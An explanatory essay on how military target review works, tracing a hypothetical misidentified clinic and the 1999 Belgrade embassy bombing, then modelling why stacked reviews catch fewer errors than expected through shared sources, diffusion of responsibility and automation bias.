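# How unverified targets pass military review, and what this means for human oversight

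## The steps between a target record and a strike

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack and with what weapon, and checking that choice before anyone fires. In a planned strike, a force chooses and reviews the target in advance, so much of this work can happen before a war begins. Analysts compile a file on a site. Intelligence agencies, targeting staff and lawyers review the file, and a commander accepts or refuses the target. With that many people involved, someone ought to notice if another person makes a mistake.

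Sometimes a target passes military review without anyone verifying what is there. In 1999 a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because American planners wrongly believed the building housed a Yugoslav military procurement office. In February 2026 two US missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that American targeting data still classed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Both targets had gone through review. In an error chain, small failures like these pass from one step to the next and together produce a wrong strike.

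*Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (Hamre, 1999), testimony to Congress by the deputy secretary of defense, divides the targeting process into four stages. The first is guidance, meaning what the president and his commanders want to achieve and avoid. In the second, development, analysts turn a proposed target into a target folder, the file that then passes from reviewer to reviewer. In the third, approval, senior officers check whether the folder fits the guidance. The fourth, execution, is the attack itself.

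### The rule books

US doctrine divides the same work into more steps, in three documents from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. The general one, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), describes a targeting cycle with six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, capabilities analysis (matching weapons to targets), the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and an assessment afterwards. *Target Development Standards* (CJCSI 3370.01, 2016) covers the folder and its review in much more detail. The third document, CJCSI 3160.01, covers no-strike lists and estimates of civilian harm.

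An outsider can't be sure of reading the rules now in force. The Pentagon released the September 2018 edition of the general doctrine under the Freedom of Information Act. The public copy of the target development standards dates from May 2016 and bears the marking "For Official Use Only"; the Federation of American Scientists hosts it. The gap is plainest for the third document. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) is on the website of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 edition is in the Pentagon's reading room. Both are out of date. Defense Daily describes a later edition, 3160.01C, as classified, and a training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites an edition E of July 2024. A command today may therefore do some things differently from the public texts. (The 2016 standards already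 let commands tailor parts of the process.)

### One site, eleven steps

In a hypothetical case, the target record for a walled compound on the edge of a provincial town lists it as a missile brigade's ammunition depot. A target record is the database entry for what a site is, where it is and who uses it. This one was correct when an analyst wrote it. The brigade moved out three years ago and a charity now runs an eye clinic in the main building, but nobody has updated the record.

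The first four columns of the table draw on the 2016 and 2018 texts. The last column is an inference. Under doctrine, each office has a question to answer, and it will tend to accept without checking anything it needs for that answer but has no clear duty to re-examine.

| Step | Who acts | What they receive | What they ask | What they take as given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target record | The office with authority over that part of the database | Intelligence reports, imagery | What is this site, where is it and who uses it? | The site has not changed since the last look |
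| Nomination | Any combatant command, service or agency | The record, with images | Does this site do something for the enemy that matters to the plan? | The record describes the site as it is now |
| Target folder | Targeteers (targeting analysts), then a quality reviewer | The nomination and the record | Does the file meet the standard? | The recorded function, unless a check for currency turns up newer evidence |
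| Precise coordinates | Analysts with a certificate in measuring points from imagery | Imagery and the part of the site to hit | Where exactly should the weapon land? | This is the right building |
| Vetting | CIA, DIA, NGA and NSA, plus any invited experts | The folder and its sources | Is the description accurate? | Their own files on the site are recent enough to judge by |
| Validation | The commander, or a general or admiral acting for him | The candidate target, with any votes and comments | Does a strike serve the commander's aims, and is it lawful? | The site is what the folder describes |
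| No-strike check | The intelligence staff, who keep the list, and the targeting staff | The site and the list | Is this a protected site? | Every protected site is on the list, in the right place |
| Collateral damage estimate | Trained and certified analysts | Aimpoint, weapon, surrounding buildings | How much civilian harm would the strike do nearby? | The target itself is military |
| Legal review | A military lawyer | The folder | Would the attack comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement? | The facts in the folder |
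| Commander's approval | The joint force commander or a delegate | A draft priority list and a briefing | Which targets, in what order, with which forces? | Earlier reviewers settled what and where the site is |
| Launch | Unit planners and crews | A tasking order | Can we carry this out, and has the situation changed? | The aimpoint marks the site that the commander approved |

In practice, the steps in these rows overlap, and the precise coordinates and the collateral damage estimate come at a later, more detailed stage of target development than vetting. The roles involved have stayed much the same, though. The Los Angeles Times lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, and places a software system called Maven between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews.

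### Building the file

The folder is a set of web pages and links that draws heavily on the target database. It describes the site, its function, its significance to the enemy, its critical parts and nearby civilian concerns. Under the 2016 standards, a targeteer who builds a folder on a facility must review the existing description "for currency and accuracy". This is one of the few points in the process where somebody has an explicit duty to doubt the record. If a compound recorded as an ammunition depot is actually a clinic, a new satellite image might show minibuses and a queue of patients, but rereading the entry would not reveal the mistake.

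If the targeteer finds a problem, another office may have to fix it. Only authorized accounts can change the controlled part of the database, so other users must file a change request.

Precise coordinates can mislead because they describe only where a point is. The analysts who measure aimpoints express them to a thousandth of a second of arc, about three centimetres on the ground, and state the likely error. The coordinates of the eye clinic's roof are excellent, but they don't show what the building is used for.

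### Vetting and validation

The difference between vetting and validation matters more than any other in the process. Vetting means checking whether the intelligence about a target is accurate, while validation means checking whether striking the target serves the commander's aims and is lawful. For the compound, vetting means checking whether it is an ammunition depot, and validation means checking whether the military should, and legally may, destroy an ammunition depot.

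Intelligence agencies vet the targets. The joint force sends its request to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles maps and imagery, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. They consider nine elements, including the site's name, location, function and description and the sources behind them. Each agency votes within its own field to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. An agency abstains when it lacks the expertise or has no intelligence of its own to check the claim against. The agencies normally have ten working days to vet a batch of about twenty targets. An expedited request shortens that to 48 hours, sometimes less.

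The Joint Chiefs of Staff's voting procedure has a rule for agencies that fail to answer. The staff must record a missing vote as missing, rather than as an abstention, and tell the officer who validates the target. The procedure has no comparable rule for votes to concur that rest on little or no current evidence. An agency whose last report on a compound is four years old could vote to concur in good faith.

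The two public texts also differ on how much vetting matters. The 2016 standards let a commander skip it, but warn that doing so "may significantly increase the commander's operational risk". Two years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff called vetting optional and advised against requiring it for every target. They reserved it for sites that the commander thinks are at high risk of mischaracterization, or that may have both military and civilian uses. They argued that if the agencies must look at everything, the difficult cases get too little attention. That is a fair point, but somebody then has to know in advance which records are likely to be wrong, and a wrong record that shows no sign of doubt won't look like a difficult case. The compound has one listed use and a clear description, so it would probably not be chosen for vetting.

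Operations staff and lawyers carry out validation. In the 2018 doctrine, its purpose is to ensure that *vetted* candidates fit the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, even though vetting is optional. If a commander skips vetting, the compound can become a valid target without any outside agency having voted on its folder. When agencies do vote, the doctrine treats their answers as information about risk and uncertainty, which doesn't bind the commander.

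A site goes through validation twice. The first validation makes it valid for planning and puts it on the joint target list or, if conditions apply, the restricted target list. The second makes it valid for engagement and puts it on a shorter list, ranked by priority. Each command also limits how old the supporting intelligence may be. Past that limit, the target should come off the list and go through vetting and validation again. Otherwise, a target is vetted again when somebody has observed a significant change in the site's function. In peacetime planning, the pictures in the folder are checked every five years, so they could predate an eye clinic that opened three years ago. In a crisis, they are checked as quickly as possible before operations begin.

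### From valid target to launch

A no-strike list is a list of protected sites, such as hospitals, schools and embassies, that the force may not attack. A site can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. The check compares the target record with the entries on the list, so it protects a clinic only if somebody has entered that clinic. Hamre told Congress in 1999 that the no-strike system was sound in concept but inadequate in practice because its databases were out of date.

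The collateral damage estimate is a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects near a target. The 2026 syllabus sets out a five-day course for the analysts, which requires a Secret clearance. The 2016 standards require the folder to give the function, distance and direction of the nearest civilian concern within a set radius of the target, or to record that there is none. The estimate informs the decision but doesn't determine it. If the expected harm exceeds the command's limits, the target goes up to the secretary of defense or the president.

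The compound would probably do well on this test. It has a wall around it and open ground on most sides, and the calculation would treat the clinic as the depot, so the estimate could come out very low. In recent years, a civilian-harm team would often have reviewed a site as well. These specialists map civilian life around targets and propose less harmful options. The Los Angeles Times reports that such reviews had become routine in the Pentagon but were never mandatory.

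Legal review has its own row in the table, although the lawyer's advice is part of validation. The lawyer advises whether the target is valid under the law of war and what restrictions should apply. The folder describes a strike on an enemy ammunition depot with few civilians nearby, and a competent lawyer may well find nothing wrong with it.

The commander decides from condensed evidence. Targeteers reduce the folder to a brief, planners build a recommended plan around many such briefs, and the commander approves, rejects or changes the draft list. If a long time has passed since validation, the intelligence agencies should get a chance to raise their concerns again. Senior officers look mostly at priority, timing and risk. Hamre said of the Belgrade case that approvers did not normally question how analysts had located a target: "We assume that the target has been properly located in geo-spatial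 terms." He added that the folder had not given them enough information to judge.

The unit that carries out the strike receives a tasking order and plans its part in detail. Doctrine calls for a last check of whether planned targets still serve the objectives and whether their locations are accurate, but it also describes the final steps for these targets as ones that "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions".

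### Planned and short-notice strikes

The steps so far apply to planned strikes, which doctrine calls deliberate targeting. In a short-notice strike (dynamic targeting), the force identifies the target minutes or hours before the attack, usually within the current 24-hour period of operations. Staff work through six quick steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They still validate the target, during the fourth step. The same general standards of care apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that the force may know less about the target before it fires. A single aircraft with both a camera and a weapon can find and attack a target with a much shorter approval process.

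Planned and short-notice targets differ in timing more than in the kind of site. The same compound could be either. If it is on a target list but not in the day's plan, and then something makes it urgent, it becomes a short-notice target with an old record, and people have less time to question it. A lorry that nobody expected has no record, so the people watching it have to judge from what their sensors show at that moment.

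That judgement is called positive identification, and allies have disagreed about when a force must make it. NATO has its own targeting doctrine, AJP-3.9, for operations that its governing council authorises. The current edition in the catalogues is NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), which the British government also publishes as guidance for commanders and staff. Member states can record reservations, and two in the previous edition, NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), are relevant to the steps above. Germany wanted it "crystal clear" that the council may put a site on the no-strike list for reasons of policy, so an attack on a listed site would not necessarily break the law. Italy held that during mission planning and execution, the fifth phase of the cycle, positive identification is always required only for short-notice strikes. On that reading, nobody has to look at the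 eye clinic again before a planned strike on it.

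## The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Unlike the invented eye clinic case, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade really happened, and few mistaken strikes have left such a full public record of who checked what. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its repression in Kosovo. Shortly before midnight on 7 May, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the embassy, killing three Chinese people and injuring at least twenty. The bombs landed where the planners intended, but the planners believed the building was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement (FDSP), the Yugoslav arms agency.

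Most of the record comes from American officials explaining their own government's mistake. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999) gives the findings that Pickering presented to the Chinese government in June as President Clinton's envoy. In July, Hamre testified to a House committee alongside George Tenet, the director of central intelligence. Tenet's testimony is the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The three men agree on nearly everything, but they drew on the same investigations, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than three independent accounts would be.

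### Finding number 2

CIA officers began to consider the FDSP as a target in March 1999. They had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. In mid-April an analyst looked for the address on three maps: commercial ones from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None marked the FDSP. The embassy had moved in 1996, so the 1989 map was too old to show its new site. The 1996 map left the embassy out, and the 1997 map still had it in Old Belgrade and showed an unnamed building on the new site.

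The government map had no street numbers either, so the analyst estimated them. According to Pickering, the analyst marked three buildings with known addresses, the Hyatt, the Intercontinental and the Serbian Socialist Party's headquarters, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The analyst then drew parallel lines from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that the house numbers at both ends of each line would match. This method works only if parallel streets use the same numbering, with odd and even numbers on the same sides, and if the sequence continues when a street changes its name. Several of those assumptions were false in New Belgrade. The building the analyst chose was the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the FDSP.

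Tenet called the techniques "intersection" and "resection". The US military teaches them for locating distant points on the ground, and they give only an approximate position. An approximate position may be good enough in open country, but in a city it can fall on the wrong building.

Satellite images did not expose the mistake. The site had a fence, a block of five or six storeys and a lower building rather like a warehouse, with no flag or seal visible from above. An intelligence official argued that an arms agency's headquarters would have fitted the same general description, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Transcript* (1999) of a press briefing three days after the bombing. *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, a summary by the American media watch group FAIR, relays another official's strong disagreement. He told the newspaper that any imagery expert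 should have seen that the building looked nothing like a warehouse or a Serbian government office. An expert shown the image without a label might have seen this, but someone who already expects a headquarters and sees a large fenced office building has less reason to check further.

The analyst worked outside the usual system. According to FAIR, the nomination came from the CIA's Counter-Proliferation Division, a small office that tracked the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction and had no experience of targeting or of the Balkans. Citing the same New York Times investigation, Jonkers (2000) adds in *Weekly Intelligence Notes*, a newsletter for former intelligence officers, that the analyst was a retired army officer on contract. He had downloaded targeting materials from a classified Pentagon site, which made his proposal look like finished professional work. The two summaries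 differ on whether the Pentagon had asked for targets or the division acted unprompted. Tenet confirmed that the CIA did not normally assemble target packages with coordinates and had no written guidelines for officers who did.

The CIA reviewed the nomination at three meetings. Nobody at any of them explained or asked how the analyst had found the building, so the package left the agency with no caveat about the location, and the guess, as Tenet put it, "took on the mantle of fact". The CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999), declassified a decade later, records that analysts on the agency's Balkan task force followed the discussion of the target on an internal message system but did not join in. They said afterwards that they had no special knowledge that would have let them correct the mistake.

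### An entry compared with itself

In late April the package went to two more sets of reviewers, one at European Command (the US military headquarters for Europe) and one at the Joint Staff in the Pentagon. They checked the coordinates on the target's data sheet against a database, and the two matched. But an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), the forerunner of today's NGA, had made the database entry for this target from those same coordinates, so the match did not show that they were correct.

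Pickering called the Belgrade check a "circular process" that could not have uncovered the original error. Similarly, if someone writes down a wrong phone number and copies it into a second address book, comparing the books can reveal a copying mistake, but only calling the number will show whose it is. The reviewers needed evidence independent of the record they were checking. A Belgrade phone book or a diplomat who had served there would have been enough.

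At the U.S. Department of Defense briefing, a reporter asked whether anyone had gone back to confirm that the coordinates belonged to the address. An official answered that in retrospect there should have been a process for that. The discussion had been more about whether the target was appropriate and what else the bombs might damage. Officials also insisted that they had not relied on a single source, and when reporters pressed them, they explained that multiple sources had given the correct street address. But only one analyst's lines on a map linked that address to a building, so the building's identification looked better supported than it was.

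Hamre told Congress that several national intelligence agencies should evaluate a target developed in Washington before anyone submits it for approval. Pickering said this package "mistakenly" received no further examination outside the Defense Department. It is hard to know how much wider vetting would have helped. Agencies that searched their own databases would have found nothing wrong, for reasons explained next. But the package might have reached someone who remembered where the FDSP was, as at least one person did.

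Approving officers normally took a target's location as given. Hamre thought they would have questioned this one if the folder had named the analyst's method, and he is probably right, since a note reading "position estimated from house numbers a mile away" would have worried most people. Without such a note, the location of an office building in a city looked as certain as that of a refinery or a railway yard, which analysts can recognise from the air. Allies relied on the same description of the target. According to FAIR, France's chief of defence staff, General Jean-Pierre Kelche, had not objected to the target because he had been told it was an arms storage facility.

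### Why the no-strike check was blind

A check for protected sites could still have caught the mistake, but only because the wrong building happened to be one. Staff searched several databases for protected sites near the coordinates. Every database that included the Chinese embassy listed it at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away. In a message to its staff a week after the bombing, the CIA (1999) named databases at the DIA, NIMA and European Command that lacked the correct location.

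Pickering explained that the three organisations had not built their target and no-strike databases independently, and that the old address had spread from one database to another. This was a shared-source error, an error in information that several reviewers rely on, so none of them can catch it.

American diplomats had visited the new embassy several times, and its address was in the phone book and the diplomatic list. A 1997 intelligence report also gave it, but the report was mainly about something else, and nobody copied the address into a database. Some CIA and Pentagon employees knew where the embassy was, but the planners, who were not looking for an embassy, did not consult them. One official at the U.S. Department of Defense briefing said that when he heard the news from Belgrade, he looked for the night's target nearest to the embassy. He picked out the defence ministry, in Old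 Belgrade, because he was still working from the wrong address.

The databases were weak on embassies because analysts had built them to catalogue targets. Tenet said that diplomatic buildings got little attention and that managers often cut database maintenance first when money was short. He already knew about the problem before the bombing. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) found that in March 1999, two months earlier, he had issued a secret strategy document calling for accurate and current databases to support military operations.

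Pickering and Tenet both argued that an up-to-date database would have exposed the mistake. They were right, but only because the building the analyst picked by mistake happened to be an embassy. If he had picked an insurance office or a block of flats, even a perfect no-strike list might have shown no conflict, and the raid would have gone ahead. A reporter at the briefing made much the same point, saying the building could have been a hospital or something else. Correct data on embassies protects embassies, but it cannot confirm that any other building is an arms agency.

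### The officer who doubted

One intelligence officer did have evidence independent of the target package. Targeting was not part of his job, and he heard about the nomination by chance. He remembered information from a few years earlier that put the FDSP a block away from the building in the package.

According to FAIR's summary, he first called an official at NIMA eight days before the strike. The official tried to arrange a meeting between him and the analyst but failed. NIMA later gave him six more images of the building, which convinced him that it was not the FDSP.

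According to Tenet, the officer telephoned the man responsible for the target at Joint Task Force Noble Anvil, the American headquarters in Naples running the operation, on Tuesday 4 May. The officer said he believed the FDSP was a block away and was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he obtained information that tended to confirm his view, but he did not manage to pass it on before he left for two days of training on 6 and 7 May. He saw no hurry because he did not know that the FDSP was already on the target list.

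He came back to his office on the afternoon of Friday 7 May and learned that the strike was planned for that night. He could not reach the man he had spoken to on Tuesday, but another officer in Naples told him that the aircraft was already on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the FDSP headquarters. The bombs fell shortly after the call. The people in Naples later said they thought he meant that the building was a legitimate FDSP target but might not be the headquarters. Memories of the call differ, according to Tenet, but nobody on either end suspected that the building was an embassy.

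That misunderstanding was easy to make because the target had been through every review. The officers in Naples took the warning as a correction to the target's description, while the caller doubted the whole identification. According to FAIR, officers there also told the New York Times that he had not made his questions sound grave enough for them to remove the target. This oddly put the burden of proof on him, although nobody had ever shown that the identification was correct.

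The warning also never reached senior CIA managers, who could perhaps have stopped the aircraft. In October 1999 the agency's accountability board asked its inspector general, among other questions, why an employee, whose name is redacted, had not told his supervisors on the day of the bombing about a conversation suggesting that the target might be the wrong building (CIA, *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999). The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing* reports that Tenet later praised one official who had voiced concern about the target early on.

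### One error in 900 targets?

Hamre said that NATO had flown over 9,300 strike sorties, attacked over 900 targets and dropped over 24,000 bombs or missiles, causing unintended damage in 30 cases. In ten of these, the weapon hit the right target but also killed civilians, as when a passenger train reached a bridge just as a bomb did. Three were human errors in identifying the target, two were mechanical failures, and investigators had not yet explained fourteen. The remaining case was the embassy. Hamre said it was the only target that analysts had misidentified during target development, and he concluded from this that the system appeared to have worked for 99.9 percent of targets.

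The 99.9 percent figure comes from one known error among about 900 targets. At the time of the testimony, nearly half of the 30 cases had no explanation, so the count could still rise. The figure is also statistically uncertain because it rests on a single error. The upper end of a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate is about one in 160.

More seriously, the figure counts only the errors that somebody discovered. China knew at once that NATO had hit its embassy, and it could make Washington explain. If the bombs had instead destroyed an empty warehouse that planners had mistaken for an army depot, the error might never have reached Hamre's list. A lack of complaints about a strike therefore does not show that anyone verified the target.

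The average also mixes very different targets, including some, such as airfields, that can be found without street numbers. Pickering said that analysts had used the street-number method only in this case, and In These Times reports Tenet's statement that the CIA had targeted only one of some 900 sites, the embassy. On the available record, the method was tried once and failed. One attempt is too few to estimate a failure rate, but it is better evidence of how far to trust the method than the other targets, which analysts had located in other ways.

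The reviews were useful in other cases. Officials at the U.S. Department of Defense briefing said that cross-checks regularly led them to drop targets or change aimpoints. In those cases, the databases contained the relevant facts.

### The claim of a deliberate attack

China never accepted that the bombing was an accident. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) lists its objections to the explanation that Pickering gave in Beijing. The ministry argued that the United States must have known where the embassy was and that it frequently updated its target databases. The ministry also found it inconceivable that a whole review process had missed the error. The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured and $28 million for the damage to the embassy, but the dispute over intent continued.

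In October 1999 two European newspapers, The Observer and Politiken, claimed that the attack was deliberate. *Nato bombed Chinese deliberately* (Sweeney, Holsoe and Vulliamy, 1999) cited unnamed military and intelligence sources, including three NATO officers in Naples, Macedonia and Brussels. They said NATO had found that the embassy was rebroadcasting signals for the Yugoslav army and had taken it off the list of prohibited targets. The officer in Naples said a map of sites to avoid showed the embassy at its correct address.

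Other facts made the story more plausible. *Two Victims in U.S. Raid Reportedly Were Spies* (Schmitt, 1999) reported that, according to American officials and a Western diplomat, the bombs had wrecked the embassy's intelligence centre and two of the three dead were intelligence officers. The foreign editor of the New York Times also called the official account "bizarre".

According to FAIR, his newspaper then investigated, and its reporter interviewed more than 30 officials in Washington and Europe and found no evidence that the bombing was deliberate. FAIR reasonably objected to this kind of reporting because the Observer's sources were mostly European officers, but the New York Times did not identify any of its own unnamed sources as European. William Arkin, a military analyst quoted in Salon's *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000), also concluded that the CIA had simply misread a map, but he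 had spoken only to American air staff.

The case for an accident is still much stronger than the case for a deliberate attack. The Observer quoted no document. Its best detail, the correct map in Naples, would not prove intent, because Pickering had already conceded that some maps showed the right location and that nobody had used them. Five large bombs on one embassy compound could well hit its intelligence rooms without anyone aiming for them. The attack also damaged American interests, since Washington needed China, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, to help settle the Kosovo conflict. The CIA's internal papers are the most persuasive evidence. In a memo that stayed closed to the public for ten years, the accountability board asked the inspector general who had been uncertain about the FDSP's location and why the doubts had gone no further. It would be odd for the agency to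 ask this in private if it had meant to bomb the embassy.

### Punishments and repairs

In April 2000 the CIA fired one mid-level employee and gave six others, including a senior officer and four managers, penalties ranging from warnings to letters of reprimand. *CIA-Embassy* (Swan, 2000) reported that the letters barred their recipients from raises and promotions for a year. A lawyer for one of the men called them scapegoats and said it was unjust to blame individuals for a system's failure. A committee of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also reviewed the bombing and advised against a criminal investigation.

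China did not accept the US explanation. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) pointed out that the two buildings looked totally different. The ministry said it was "hard for people to believe" that several individuals had neglected their duties and that every level of review had missed the resulting error. The Los Angeles Times' *China Still Unappeased on Embassy Bombing* (2000) reports that the State Department declined to explain further.

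The US government began fixing the system within weeks of the bombing. The DIA and NIMA set up a rapid procedure for urgent corrections to their databases. New city maps marked diplomatic and other no-strike sites in and around Belgrade. Pickering promised that all parts of the government would have to report when a foreign embassy moved or opened. Tenet added that in future conflicts Washington would ask other governments where their buildings were. This last measure is the most interesting because it would bring in evidence from outside the shared databases.

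Most of this dealt with the embassy's missing address and would do little to prevent an analyst from misidentifying an office block. Hamre also proposed that the target folder describe how the analyst had located the site, with a higher standard for office buildings in cities than for large, distinctive structures. The margin of error that analysts now attach to coordinates would not have revealed the mistake in Belgrade, because the coordinates were accurate for the building the analyst had picked.

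## Why several reviews can catch little more than one

The wrong building in Belgrade got through every review, which could have happened without unusual carelessness. Simple arithmetic shows that a series of reviews can miss many errors even when every reviewer is competent. In several experiments, people also checked less when they knew somebody else was checking.

### The arithmetic of stacked reviews

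All the numbers in the arithmetic are illustrative. They are not estimates of how well real target reviewers perform.

Suppose that a target record is wrong and that a reviewer has a 70 percent chance, d, of noticing. The reviewer misses the error 30 percent of the time. If a second reviewer is just as good and works independently, both miss it in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, of cases. For n such reviewers, the miss rate is (1 − d)^n, so four would miss only 0.8 percent of errors.

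This is the argument for redundancy, having several parts or people do the same job so that one can make up for another's failure. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, starts from the same 70 percent detection rate and calculates that a second person raises it to 91 percent and a third to 97.3 percent. But Cymek adds that people who do the same job are rarely completely independent. Reviewers are independent if one missing an error doesn't make the next more likely to miss it.

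It is also easy to count too many reviewers, because n includes only people who check the fact that is wrong. The lawyer in the eye clinic case takes the site's function as given, so the legal review does not help catch that error.

Reviewers who do check the fact may all look it up in the same place. Let s be the share of errors that are in this shared source, which no reviewer can catch. The miss rate becomes s + (1 − s)(1 − d)^n. With s at 0.3, four reviewers miss about 31 percent of errors, compared with 0.8 percent when s is 0.

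Out of 1,000 wrong records, 300 have errors that come from the shared source, and the four reviewers miss all of them. They also miss about six of the other 700. A fifth reviewer with the same database would catch about four of those six and none of the 300, so the miss rate would barely fall. If the fifth person instead made an independent check, such as telephoning someone in the town, and caught 70 percent of all errors, including those from the shared source, the miss rate would fall to about 9 percent. The circular check of 1999 added as little as a fifth reviewer with the same database would.

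Reviewers who don't share a source can also miss errors because each relies on the others and checks less carefully. If this lowers d, the chance that a reviewer catches an error, from 0.7 to 0.3, four such reviewers together miss 24 percent of errors, while two careful ones miss 9 percent. It would take seven inattentive reviewers to do better than the careful pair.

| Reviewers | Careful, no shared source | Careful, 30% of errors in a shared source | Inattentive, no shared source | Inattentive, 30% of errors in a shared source |
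|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% missed | 51% | n/a | n/a |
| 2 | 9% | 36% | 49% | 64% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 31% | 24% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 30% | 17% | 42% |

When both problems occur together, four reviewers miss 47 percent of errors. One careful reviewer working from the same flawed source would miss 51 percent, so the other three add very little.

Even this is a little generous, because some mistakes are harder to see than others. An office building that looks like any other, for example, is a hard case for every reviewer. Suppose that half of all errors are easy, with a 95 percent chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 45 percent chance. The average is still 70 percent, but four careful, independent reviewers miss 4.6 percent of errors instead of 0.8 percent, because the others are more likely to miss an error that one has missed.

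### Counting one approval four times

When an officer opens a target folder that four people have already approved, how sure should he be that the target is what the folder describes?

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers pass every correct target and 30 percent of the wrong ones. After one review, 900 correct targets and 30 wrong ones remain, so an approved target has about a 1 in 31 chance of being wrong. After four independent reviews, fewer than one wrong target remains on average, and the chance falls to about 1 in 1,100.

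But perhaps only the first reviewer looked at any evidence, and the other three approved because he did. Their approvals then add no new information, and the chance of error is still 1 in 31. An officer who treats the four approvals as independent will underestimate the risk by a factor of about 36. He can't easily detect the mistake, because a copied approval and a real one look the same in the folder.

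The mistake also reinforces itself. Someone who believes the risk is 1 in 1,100 has little reason to spend an afternoon checking old imagery, so he approves the target, and the next reader sees five approvals.

### Do people check less when others are checking?

The fall in d from 0.7 to 0.3 was an assumption. The classic evidence that the presence of others changes what people do comes from Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They told 72 students they would discuss college life over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a room, and the other voices were recordings. One of the recorded speakers then seemed to have a violent seizure. The student couldn't hear whether anyone else was responding.

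Eighty-five percent of the students who thought they were the only listener went for help before the victim's voice cut off. The figure fell to 62 percent among those who thought there was one other listener, and to 31 percent among those who thought there were four others. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that when several people could act, each feels less responsible for acting. They also pointed out that a bystander who can't see the others can assume that one of them is already helping.

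A footnote in the study uses the same formula as for stacked reviews to calculate the chance that at least one person would help. Based on the study's percentages, that chance by the end of the seizure is 85 percent with one bystander, 86 percent with two and 84 percent with five, so four extra people made almost no difference. Early in the seizure, they made help less likely. After 45 seconds, a lone bystander had about a 50 percent chance of having responded, while nobody in the five-person case had. These groups of bystanders are hypothetical, since each session had only one real participant, and the figures for each group size come from 13 to 26 people.

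Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Students said that the other listeners had made no difference to their behaviour, so asking reviewers whether they rely on each other may not be much use.

A frightened student's situation is very different from that of a targeting analyst, who has an assigned job and usually some time to do it. Later experiments on monitoring, which are closer to the analyst's situation, test for social loafing, the tendency of people to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone.

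*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes an experiment in which 36 people did three tasks in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. One task was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. Some participants believed they alone were responsible for checking, and others believed a partner was making the same checks. Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked about 112 on average, and people with a partner about 85. Together, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If each partner had checked about 112 and chosen them independently, the two would have covered about 137.

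The automation never failed in that experiment, so it measured effort rather than missed errors. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) added failures for people to find. Participants with a partner found 25 percent fewer of them than people working alone, and again the pairs did no better than individuals. This happened only when participants expected the team to be evaluated. When they expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. Social loafing therefore seems to depend heavily on whether anyone will find out who did the checking. Target reviewers may never find out that a target they approved was wrong, especially if nobody investigates the strike.

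Attention can also fail without a drop in effort. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some students worked alone. Others received boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects already. A robot arm did move over real boards, but the experimenters had scripted its results. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then five defects had no marks. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, and students working after the robot found 3.3.

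The two groups spent about the same time on the boards and searched about the same area. Cymek and colleagues think the students who worked after the robot probably kept moving over the images but paid less attention to what they saw. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, without enough checking. A supervisor who checked a log of how long each reviewer had a folder open could not have told the two groups apart.

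### When a second person helps

Other results favor double-checking much more. Cymek had people search simulated mammograms for rare targets, either alone or as one of two inspectors working in sequence. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had found. Neither inspector slacked off, and pairs found 71 percent of the targets, compared with 40 percent for people working alone. That was slightly more than the 65 percent expected from two people working independently.

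In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a reliable colleague. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. When the marks stopped in the last quarter of the session, the second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone, and pairs still found 67 percent of targets, compared with 36 percent for individuals. However, the second inspectors raised far fewer false alarms than the first, 0.4 per person compared with 3.8. This could mean that they were more accurate, or that they had become reluctant to disagree with a colleague who was usually right.

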